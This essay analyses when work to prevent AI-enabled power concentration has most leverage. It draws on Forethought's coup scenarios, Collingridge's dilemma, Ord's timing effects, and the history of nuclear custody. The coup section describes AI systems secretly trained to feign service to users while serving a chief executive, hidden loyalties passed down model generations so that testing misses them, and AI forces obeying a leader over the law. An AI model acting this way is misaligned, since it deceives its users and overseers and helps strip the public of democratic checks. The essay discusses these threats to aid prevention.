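# When work to prevent AI-enabled power concentration counts most: timing and windows of leverage

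## What AI-enabled power concentration is, and why timing matters

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group using advanced artificial intelligence to gain large and unchecked power over everyone else. The group could be a head of state with a few advisers, the top executives of a company that builds AI, or a circle of generals. Rulers and companies have always needed many other people to do anything big, and those people can object, resign, strike or leak. Sufficiently capable AI would let a few people manage without them. How much can be done to prevent this probably depends on timing. For example, a rule that is easy to introduce before an army buys its AI systems may be very hard to add once the army depends on them.

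Power is already uneven, but it is still spread out. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Large undertakings also need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to keep running. Hadshar fears a world in which AI does the work and a handful of people make all the important decisions.

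Definitions differ mainly over how long the condition has to last. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, require that AI help an actor acquire power, that the actor use that power to disempower most people, and that the new order become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* refers more briefly to "durable control over the lives of everyone else". Even a very rich firm that dominates its market for a decade and then loses it to a rival would not meet Stead and Hobbs's definition.

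### Three ways to do without other people

The fullest account of how a small group might use AI to seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, which was far beyond the systems available when they wrote. They name three things that would make a coup easier: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

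An AI system is loyal, in this sense, when its developers have trained it to put one person's instructions ahead of the law. Suppose tension with a rival power is rising and a defence ministry buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the machines obey him, and nobody wants to delay delivery. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes what could happen next. A president with such a force can have drones clear a protest that human soldiers would have left alone, then ignore one check on his power after another as it becomes clear that nobody can stop him. He doesn't need a brilliant strategist, since the plan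 is obvious. Davidson thinks he needs only a tenth of the machines to obey him, if the rest default to doing nothing when it is constitutionally unclear what they should do. Small forces have succeeded before, as when sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

Hidden loyalties start inside an AI company. A chief executive who has replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell them to build the next generation so that it appears to serve its users while working for him. That generation could build its successor the same way, and an army might eventually buy combat systems from this line, test them hard and find nothing. In 2025 Forethought's researchers thought such a scheme would be very difficult to hide, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might notice. Once AI does the research, those people will no longer be there to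 notice, though detection should improve as well. Training a model to be secretly loyal may leave traces in the data, but auditors can find them only if the company lets them look. So the crucial moment may come long before any army buys the systems.

In one scenario for a coup through exclusive access, a company's AI automates AI research, then other mental work, then factory work. The company replaces its own staff, invents in months what would otherwise take years, and raises trillions of dollars. When the government moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has his factories make tiny drones that neutralise the leading officials, and he declares himself acting head of state. Davidson conceded to AXRP that a coup through exclusive access alone relies on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. He thinks it more likely that a leader would use such access to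 get loyal systems into the army. The drone scenario still matters for timing because it is the only one of Forethought's four military routes that can work before the armed forces deploy their own autonomous systems. Careful contracts between an army and its suppliers would not prevent it.

### Why it might not reverse

Coups sometimes collapse because people stop cooperating with the new rulers. Davidson's example is Ghana, where soldiers took power but handed it back to a more democratic government after widespread dissatisfaction. A regime that can staff its ministries and power stations with AI is less vulnerable to this. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that a government can lock people up but cannot take their labour from them, which gives ordinary people bargaining power. If AI does everything of economic value, most people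 have nothing left to withhold. Stead and Hobbs call this human redundancy and extend the idea to soldiers and the officials who enforce the law.

Other things that have ended dictatorships might also disappear. AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a regime with no rivals left would face neither threat. Hadshar also suggests that several surviving powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world, though she does not know whether the technology would allow it.

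This argument assumes that AI can do nearly all work, including using force. No historical case exists to test that assumption. The argument weakens if AI falls short of that point, because a regime that still needs electricians has to keep them reasonably willing to work. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stayed at the level it had reached at the time of their conversation. Progress could also stall, competitors could stay close behind the leader, and the many people who hold some power today could defend it. The claim that the harm would be permanent therefore depends on the assumption about AI's capabilities. If that assumption holds, nobody gets a second attempt at prevention, and later efforts would achieve almost nothing.

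### Leverage, windows and entrenchment

Three terms help in comparing effort at different dates. Leverage is how much an outcome changes for a given amount of effort, money or pressure. A window is a limited period in which leverage over a decision is much higher than before or after. Entrenchment is the process by which a rule, structure or dependence becomes hard to change.

Renting a flat illustrates all of them. While the flat is empty and the lease is unsigned, one email may be enough to get a clause allowing a dog. Before the landlord advertises, the tenant has nobody to write to, and after she signs, he will politely refuse the same request. Five years later, her children go to a nearby school, and the landlord knows that moving would be worse for her than a rent rise. Her dependence has entrenched his terms. Entrenchment also protects good terms won early: if she had got the dog clause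 into the first lease, he would now find it awkward to remove.

People concerned with AI and power most often propose three windows for preventive work. One is the time before governance at the leading AI companies becomes hard to change, while human staff still do much of the work and can refuse to do it. Forethought's researchers want these companies to have strong independent boards, and employees who keep their influence even after AI could replace them. Staff will presumably find it easier to get a promise of lasting influence while the company still needs them.

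Another window is the period before the security services (the armed forces, intelligence agencies and police) build frontier AI, the most capable general systems of the day, into their work. As Davidson remarked on the AXRP podcast, militaries have never asked a drone to check whether an order is legal. Unless somebody changes that default before machines replace soldiers, it will carry over to the machines. Once AI is built in, a service may have no substitute for it, which is why Stead and Hobbs count technological dependency as a separate form of entrenchment.

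A crisis such as a war or an AI accident can bring reformers attention and votes that they could not get in a quiet year. Forethought's researchers mostly see danger in crises, because governments under threat deploy systems fast, sometimes under emergency powers and with little oversight, and a badly designed chain of command can go unnoticed. A crisis gives leverage to whoever has a plan ready, who may be someone the safeguards were meant to stop.

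### A deadline set by capability

In April 2025, Forethought argued that safeguards must be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully help with a coup, and that preparation therefore had to start immediately. Its researchers thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. Rules written early may target the wrong systems, but the argument for starting early anyway is that the work is slow and there may be little warning.

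The slow part is deciding what the rules should require. A rule to follow the law is unclear when two authorities in a constitutional crisis each claim that the law is on their side. Lobbying is legal but can be a step in a power grab. A rule strict enough to block every such step could make the AI system much less useful for ordinary government work, which would give a leader a respectable reason to scrap the rule. If AI speeds up its own development, it could become skilled at weapons design, hacking and persuasion at about the same time, leaving no time in between to draft rules. Laws are hard to pass and hard to repeal, whereas a company can adopt or drop an internal policy quickly, so people who start late may have time only for company policies.

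Forethought's researchers acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Part of their reply is that some safeguards need more than one party's consent to undo. For example, a government cannot by itself rewrite the terms on which a company supplies its AI. Other safeguards are more likely to survive if they barely slow work down, since a chief executive cannot easily blame lost productivity on a security measure that researchers hardly notice. The researchers also suspect that many potential usurpers would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, removing easy chances would prevent most attempts, even where a determined person could have got round the safeguards. And because few people know in advance who will be in a position to seize power, even the powerful have a reason to support limits on everyone.

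These replies vary in strength. The point about contracts is sound but limited, because a government can pressure a supplier or find another one. The 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on military use, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot, is an example. The claim about opportunists gives the most support to early work, but Forethought offers no cases for it. Davidson's own example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. That looks more like a patient removal of checks, one at a time. Even so, the process took years, and each check that a leader has to remove gives other people a chance to object.

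The argument for mutual limits works on leaders who cannot tell who will come out ahead. Once one company or government has a clear lead, its head knows who stands to gain, and the argument no longer works on the person who most needs to accept the limits. If this reasoning is right, the time to build agreement is while several contenders still think they might lose.

### How few people work on it

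Hadshar estimates in the 80,000 Hours profile that a few dozen people at a handful of organisations are working to reduce the risk, and that even fewer do so full time. The estimate leaves out the many lawyers, officials, academics and campaigners who work on ordinary checks on power. As of September 2025 she knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million, with more money available privately. 80,000 Hours had not revised these figures a year later.

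The round appears to be the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The institute offered up to $4 million and has since chosen 13 projects, ranging from technical work to investigative journalism, or about $300,000 each if it spent the whole sum. Longview Philanthropy followed with a call that closed on 2 July 2026. It expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for six to eighteen months, across twelve areas, and offered separate funding to people who want to move into the field. Longview gave no total budget or head count, though it too called the area nascent and short of people.

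An undated post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, describes a still smaller field, made up largely of Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI, which its author was openly promoting. 80,000 Hours lists six organisations that have researched the problem or taken an interest in it, and only Forethought is on both lists. The same few people also appear repeatedly. Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile and commented on drafts of Stead and Hobbs's definition, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judgements would be.

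## Whether early or late work is worth more

A few dozen people with a few million dollars have to choose when to act as well as what to act on. Acting early takes little money and meets little resistance, but they have to guess which rule will matter. If they wait until they can see which rule matters, hardly anyone will be able to change it.

Suppose a lawyer wants to stop heads of state from turning military AI on their own citizens. Ten years before any army buys such systems, her defence ministry might accept almost any clause she drafts. But she doesn't know whether the danger will come from armed drones, from software that picks targets, or from an AI adviser whose recommendations officials stop questioning. If she writes a clause about drones and the danger comes from the adviser, her clause won't help. Ten years later she knows what to write, but the army already depends on its supplier,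 so the ministry may find it harder to insist on the clause.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston, gave the standard statement of this complaint in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid harm from a technology, people have to know the harm is coming and be able to change the technology. They lack the knowledge early on, and by the time they have it, change has become slow and expensive. The first difficulty is usually called the information problem and the second the power problem. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him on the information problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

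Marvin Croy, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about the damage, but changing the car would mean changing much else that depends on it.

Dependence of this kind is only one reason why technologies become hard to change. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, stresses that companies and customers acquire a stake in a technology and defend it. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), draw two further reasons from Collingridge's work. The first is that competitors all try to improve the same design instead of looking for alternatives. The second is that the experts who know most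 about a technology tend to serve the large organisations and governments that pay them. Collingridge also described a trap he called the hedging circle, in which energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, and the planners take the rise as proof that they were right. Armies could do something similar with AI if each bought more systems in case its rival did.

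There might be a good period between the two bad ones, when people know enough to write a sensible rule and can still get it adopted. How long it lasts depends partly on how fast lawmakers work. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with the pacing problem, legal scholars' term for the built-in slowness of legal institutions compared with technology. If a law takes four years to pass and an army comes to depend on an AI system three years after first trying it, legislators who wait for the trial before starting on the law will miss the good period.

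### How well the dilemma stands up

Taken literally, Collingridge's dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology. Parson compared this with several decades of environmental and safety regulation and found it false. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators also did well with civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge thought was the strongest example of his dilemma. Engineers could not calculate every way a reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone wanted strict safety, so designers added layers of protection. But Parson considers nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons unresolved.

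Regulators struggled when a technology caused harm in a way nobody had known about. People thought chlorofluorocarbons were harmless, for example, until chemists discovered in the 1970s that the chemicals destroy ozone. Regulators also struggled when the harm depended on how people would respond to the technology, and when a single name covered many different things. Parson lists artificial intelligence as an example of such a name.

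AI-enabled power concentration is partly an easy case by these standards, because people have long known that an army that obeys one person is dangerous. The information problem is therefore milder than it was for ozone. But it is still uncertain which company, contract or system the danger will come through, and that depends on political choices nobody has made yet.

Delay is more dangerous with concentrated power than with pollution. Parson notes that campaigners against pollution often lose the first round or two, but their position improves with time. As the pollution grows, it becomes easier to prove that it matters, and as engineers improve the remedies, it becomes cheaper to act. He counts this as success only because the environment could withstand the delay. A person who is gathering unchecked power becomes better able to defeat campaigners as the problem grows, and might also control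 the police and courts that would have to enforce any rule against him.

It is also hard to know which period one is in. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge was never very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They think the dilemma is weaker than it was in the 1970s, because so much research now has a practical purpose from the start, and outsiders can discuss that purpose before a product exists. Croy objects that the dilemma leaves out the middle cases, where people can make reasonable predictions to some degree, and he thinks these include many technologies, perhaps most. Someone in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than someone in 1908 could forecast the effects of cars. Military AI looks more like the electric car, because armies have long experience of what happens when they buy weapons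 from a few large suppliers. If Croy is right, the useful question about any proposed rule is how much people already know, which will differ from rule to rule.

### Ord's five effects

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of one person's work does the most to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He found one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

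The effect that favours waiting is nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is or how best to deal with it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the most important risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have been working on policy. People might also have built tools by then that would have made her task much easier. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting.

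Course setting is work that changes the direction of everyone else's effort, and it is worth more the sooner it happens. If the few dozen people who work on power concentration are all drafting rules for armies when the greater danger lies inside AI companies, a month spent discovering this now redirects years of labour, while the same discovery ten years later redirects only the work that remains.

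Self-improvement covers lasting gains in what a person or organisation can do. It is better to take a degree at twenty than at fifty, because there is longer to use it. Ord includes political influence here, as well as anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. He counts only gains that need little upkeep, which matters for influence because a friendship with a minister is worth much less after the minister loses office.

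Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in a bank or the stock market might earn a few per cent a year after inflation, which doubles it in two or three decades. Recruiting can work much faster, because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought that one early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours later. Recruitment slows once the easiest people to reach have joined. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

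The last effect is serial depth. Some work has to happen in stages, so extra workers do not speed it up much. In preventing power concentration, for example, lawyers have to decide what a rule should require before engineers can train an AI system to follow it, and testers cannot check the training until the engineers have finished. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, which is a reason to start a little before the deadline but not decades before.

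These effects lead Ord to distinguish two kinds of work. General-purpose work builds resources such as money, influence and supporters, which people can use for whatever turns out to matter. Specific work goes into a particular rule, contract or decision. Nearsightedness does great damage to specific work and much less to general-purpose work, so Ord recommended doing more general-purpose work early and more specific work later. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time he was writing was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. Ord offers no data or calculation to support these guesses, and he does not say exactly what the "ten times" compares.

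He made an exception for early specific research that is needed to find out whether a risk is real, to persuade academics to take it seriously, or to give a movement something concrete to talk about. He still valued this research mainly for its effect on direction and growth. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups is a good example, since much of it is about which dangers deserve attention.

Ord's advice also depended on how much time he expected to have. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, which gave him 25 to 35 years. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2026 interview, Ord's own median for AI that could transform the world is now 2038, and he stresses that it could come much sooner. With twelve years left instead of thirty, growth has less time to produce benefits,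 and specific work is closer to the threat it addresses.

Nobody has measured whether the advice was right. Twelve years after the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a curator there revived it and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into money, influence and general skills. One reader replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that efforts that were growing well had repeatedly lost people to other work. That supports Ord, but it is one participant's impression, and we can't know what a different allocation would have achieved.

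### A worked example

The two halves of Collingridge's dilemma and Ord's point about growth fit into a short formula:

Value per unit of money = (chance that the work targets the right rule) × (chance that people can still change that rule) ÷ cost

The numbers below are made up and describe a hypothetical campaign to limit what a government may do with military AI. The cost is for one serious attempt, in units of, say, a million dollars.

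| Period | Chance of the right target | Chance of still changing it | Cost | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: no contract exists | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Middle: the ministry is negotiating | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Late: the army depends on the system | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.009 |

A value of 0.08 means that each unit of money buys an 8% chance of getting the right rule. Middle work does slightly better than early work, and late work does far worse than either. The late campaigner has a 90% chance of knowing what to ask for, but she pays five times as much and has only a 5% chance of being able to change anything.

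In a simple example of Ord's argument, the early campaigner instead keeps her money, increases it by half through investment or fundraising, and spends it in the middle period. Each original unit becomes 1.5 units, worth 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.15, which is nearly twice its value if spent early.

The calculation assumes that the middle period comes. The 0.5 in the table covers only the chance that she finds the ministry's position already fixed when negotiations begin, but there may be no negotiations. A war could lead the ministry to sign an emergency contract in a week, or AI could improve so fast that the army depends on it before anyone has drafted terms. If q is the chance that the middle period never comes, the saved money is worth 0.15 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.08 when q is more than about 47%. So on these numbers she should save unless she thinks q is higher than that.

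The 47% threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If she could still spend her savings in the late period after missing the middle one, the threshold would rise to about 51%. If her money didn't grow at all, the threshold would drop to 20%. If she could increase her money tenfold, saving would be better unless q were above 92%. Growing it by half at 3% a year above inflation would take about fourteen years, longer than Ord now expects to have, so she would probably need to raise money or recruit people rather than invest.

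The chance of targeting the right rule early matters just as much. If hers were 0.2 instead of 0.1, spending early would be worth 0.16, and she should not save even if the middle period were certain to come. For some rules 0.2 looks too low. For example, a rule that an army's AI should not put one person's orders above the law would be right whichever company builds the AI and whatever it runs on, even if the exact wording is hard to settle. For a clause about a particular product or type of weapon, even 0.1 may be too high. This suggests doing specific work early on the few rules that would be right in almost any future, and building up money and people for the rest.

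The formula also leaves out diminishing returns. The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the hundredth, which is a reason to spread money across the periods. More seriously, the formula assigns a wrong rule a value of zero.

### When an early rule is wrong

Early rules can do harm if they are wrong. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that early interventions can lock systems into paths that later regulation struggles to correct. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, cites early attempts to regulate cyberspace as examples of over-extension. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the EU AI Act for relying on fixed categories that presume people can define risks in advance.

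In the worked example, the campaigner targets the wrong rule nine times out of ten in the early period. If a wrong rule is as easy to get adopted as the right one, each unit of money buys an average of 0.72 wrong rules and 0.08 right ones. Early work is then worth nothing overall if a wrong rule does a ninth as much harm as the right one does good. The same amount of harm would reduce the value of work in the middle period by about a sixth.

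A rule that bans one kind of armed drone might do harm by persuading legislators that they have dealt with the problem. A rule that puts a single official in charge of all military AI would create the post that a would-be dictator needs, even though it might look like accountability.

### Keeping early rules easy to correct

Collingridge thought reliable prediction was impossible early on, so he responded to his dilemma by looking for ways to make mistakes easier to correct. A decision is easy to correct, in his sense, if people can discover a mistake and undo its effects quickly and at little expense. He therefore favoured keeping several options open, choosing many small units over a few huge ones, and avoiding large unrecoverable costs. Genus and Stirling complain that most people who cite the dilemma ignore this part of his work.

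An army that followed Collingridge's advice might buy AI from three suppliers on two-year contracts and review the restrictions at each renewal. It would pay more and lose some efficiency, but a badly written clause would bind it for two years at most, and it could drop a supplier without shutting down its command system. Others have proposed similar approaches to regulation. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* recommends that lawmakers treat policies as provisional and plan from the outset how to revise or reverse them. Parson wants controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. He also suggests trying to work out early how people might want to use a new capability. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) similarly proposes studying the different futures a technology might lead to before they arrive.

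Croy's main objection is that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew cars would cause it. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge says, nobody can use his advice to work out which option will be cheapest to correct. Croy would settle for making sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct. Liebert and Schmidt worry that Collingridge's criteria, taken strictly, could stop people from developing new technologies at all.

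Croy's objection is weaker for contracts than for cars, because a ministry can compare a two-year contract with a twenty-year one before it knows what will go wrong. The objection is stronger in a race, since people short of time can, he argues, reasonably choose a less flexible option. A government that believes a rival is about to overtake it will be tempted to sign the twenty-year contract.

Genus and Stirling raise two further problems. Collingridge wanted change in small steps, which is awkward for problems that need fast, sweeping change. They reply in his defense that small steps can add up to large ones, but admit the tension remains. They also say he never explained who should count as affected by a technology, or how those people could prevail against more powerful interests.

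For power concentration this last gap is the most serious, because a rule that is easy to correct is also easy to remove. A president who dislikes a restriction on his drones will describe scrapping it as correcting a mistake. Collingridge offers part of an answer in his later view, quoted by Genus and Stirling, that learning by trial and error requires groups that share power, "each having a veto". A restriction on military AI could follow the same principle if the legislature could tighten it alone but the president could not loosen it without the legislature's agreement. Bad restrictions would then be harder to remove, and some would survive for years because one party refused to give way. That seems worth accepting for the handful of rules that limit a leader's control over armed force, but it is much harder to justify for technical standards, which go out of date quickly.

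Parson's version has a similar weakness. Someone has to change the rules as knowledge improves, and he would give more of that authority to technical experts. He accepts that this moves some power from elected bodies to technocrats. That may be tolerable in pollution control, but it seems a poor way to stop a small group from escaping oversight, because it gives wide discretion to another small group.

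### Giving power-seekers ideas

Early work may also do harm before anyone adopts a rule. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about AI-enabled power concentration could show ambitious people how to achieve it and stir up opposition from those who would benefit. It could also start a scramble in which people seize power because they expect others to. Some remedies could reduce one risk but increase another. For example, stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official.

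The importance of this concern depends on what the work reveals. A president could realise without reading any research that an army of obedient machines would be useful to him. But a detailed account of how to hide a secret loyalty in an AI system could be new and useful to someone who wanted to do it. 80,000 Hours recommends using less adversarial language and favouring work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits of AI systems, over detailed descriptions of threats.

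Following that advice makes it harder to find out which rules to write, because people learn this by describing threats in detail. A campaigner who avoids doing so will target their work less well, and poor targeting is the main weakness of early work in the worked example. One compromise would be to circulate the most sensitive details only among people who can fix the problem, though this relies on a small group's judgement about whom to trust.

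The danger also affects Ord's preference for growth. Recruiting supporters means telling many people about the problem years before most of them can do anything about it. Partly for fear of doing harm, 80,000 Hours advises most people just to keep the risk in mind for now, and encourages only those who are well placed to work on it directly. A movement that follows this advice will grow more slowly than the one Ord had in mind.

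## How founding rules were set for earlier technologies

Collingridge and Ord made general arguments about when effort counts most. Historical cases are a rougher but more concrete test of those arguments. People have tried to set lasting rules for atomic energy, genetic engineering and police use of facial recognition, starting at a very different stage in each case.

### What makes a juncture critical

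Political scientists who study institutions often describe long stable stretches interrupted by short periods of upheaval, which they call critical junctures. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen complained that their colleagues used the term casually, and defined it as a fairly short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. The period only has to be short compared with what follows, so a decade can count if the outcome is a century away.

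Powerful people make most of the choices that matter when founding rules are set. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once, each driver picks a side of the road, and chance events, such as a dog running into traffic, eventually tip everyone onto one side. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe, politicians made much of that choice. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent.

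They warn that a moment can be critical for one institution and unimportant for another. A war, for example, might transform a country's army but leave its courts unchanged. They also warn that a critical juncture can end without change. If people could have changed an institution, seriously considered doing so and decided against it, the period was still critical. Researchers who look only at the moments that produced change cannot tell which decisions made the difference. Capoccia avoided this problem in an earlier study of Europe between the world wars by comparing democracies that collapsed with democracies that came close to collapse but survived.

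A tipping point differs from a juncture. If pressure builds steadily for decades until an institution gives way, choices made at the end don't matter much more than earlier ones. Someone who mistakes a slow build-up for a juncture will save their effort for a moment that has no special importance.

### Who should hold the bomb

When the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, its government already owned the laboratories, plants, uranium and remaining bombs. Congress could therefore settle who controlled atomic energy with a single statute, which took a year.

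War Department lawyers drafted the first atomic energy bill, known as May-Johnson. It would have set up a part-time commission and let serving officers sit on it and run its daily work. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against the bill, partly because it would have made them liable to up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy. In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with five full-time civilian commissioners, and presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) that it was not entirely fair to attack May-Johnson as a "military" bill. The attack succeeded anyway, because people with quite different worries could join in. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) quotes Byron Miller, a lawyer, who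 recalled that some saw a choice between war and peace, that scientists dreaded taking orders from officers who did not understand the work, and that a few people were thinking about democratic tradition.

In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets. Conservatives in Congress used the alarm to tighten the atomic energy bill, so that all information about making nuclear weapons became secret from the moment anyone produced it. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947. The Act created a military liaison committee, which according to the Nuclear Museum could make recommendations but had no final authority, and a powerful congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It also let the president order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed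 forces whenever he thought national defence required it.

David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, believed that an agency's habits in its first years would determine its later powers, and he fought hard to keep the bombs in the Commission's custody. The generals argued that they would need weapons immediately in an emergency, and that soldiers could not rely on a bomb they had never handled. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. The dispute had little practical effect in 1947, because the country had nuclear material for only 13 bombs and would have needed weeks to use one. When the military pressed for custody during the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman refused.

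The Commission then lost custody in stages. In June 1950 Truman let the military have 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training. Later that year he sent non-nuclear parts to Britain, Guam and some aircraft carriers but kept the cores at home. In April 1951, as Chinese and Soviet forces massed near Korea, he sent a few complete weapons to Guam without consulting the Commission. Gordon Dean, by then its chairman, considered this the end of civilian responsibility for part of the stockpile. In June 1953 President Eisenhower gave the military enough cores to match the assemblies it already held.

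Eisenhower did keep the largest bombs, those above 600 kilotons, in the Commission's custody, even on military bases and ships. The Commission therefore had to post civilian guardians at sea, which soon proved impractical. From autumn 1956 it appointed the ships' commanding officers as its custodians, so naval officers held the bombs on behalf of a civilian agency. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in February 1959, and the military then held about 82% of the stockpile.

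According to an official chronology from 1961, the Commission's share was under 10%, and concerted efforts to defend civilian control had ended in the spring of 1956. Sam Belk, a White House aide who forwarded the chronology in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, guessed that the Commission still wanted custody and had found a "rather poor way of saying it". In 1966 the Commission itself proposed giving up the rest. Its separate guards filled 36 posts and cost $293,000 a year, and it no longer saw a purpose for them. President Johnson agreed in February 1967.

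Wellerstein finds no single decision behind the move away from civilian custody. The Soviet bomb made speed seem vital, and later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal had. Weapons designers also began sealing the core inside the bomb, which made it harder for one agency to hold the core while another held the rest. He warns against overstating the role of these designs, because a government that cared most about civilian custody could have asked for different ones.

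The founding rule on custody lasted little more than a decade, and nobody had to repeal it, because the Act had given the president the power to make each transfer. Other founding rules lasted much longer. Civilian agencies still design and build American warheads, and the secrecy rules remain in force. The principle that only a president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons also survived, although from 1957 Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission for certain emergencies.

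Congress's committee proved a more durable check than the Commission. In 1960 the United States was preparing to let allied aircraft fly armed with American bombs. Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman, told officials that American custody ended once the planes took off. The Defense and State Departments disagreed, but pressure from the committee helped lead to permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from setting off a weapon. The United States began installing them on weapons in Europe in the 1960s. The 1946 Act had given Congress a permanent right to ask questions, and fifteen years later this let people who had lost the argument about who should hold the bombs recover some control by other means.

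Civilian custody of the bomb had a weakness from the beginning as a guard against a small group taking power. It kept the bomb from the generals, but the commissioners worked for the president, who could give the generals access by signing a letter.

### International control and the vote of December 1946

While Congress argued over domestic control, other officials were trying to keep any single country from controlling the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the war ended, but neither agreed. In March 1946 a group of consultants under Lilienthal wrote a plan for Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state. The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that a ban relying on inspection alone offered "no prospect for security against atomic warfare", as quoted by HistoryCentral.

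The report argued that uranium for a power station and uranium for a bomb come from the same mines and pass through similar plants, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants proposed instead that an international authority should own the raw materials and do all the dangerous work itself. If any country then opened its own uranium mine or enrichment plant, that alone would be a warning, whatever the country claimed to be doing. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lasting advantage.

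Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first, with existing stocks destroyed within three months, and insisted on keeping the veto. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Y-12 National Security Complex, which enriched uranium for American bombs, notes that production continued at full speed during the talks.

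By December 1946 even friendly delegations were tired of Baruch. Time's *Atomic Age*, a report from that month, describes him as treating the slightest suggested change as an outrage. Most of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission opposed his demand for an immediate vote. He accepted a Canadian compromise, and on 20 December the commission approved the plan in principle. Gromyko walked out of the discussion. On 30 December the commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, explains that the vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

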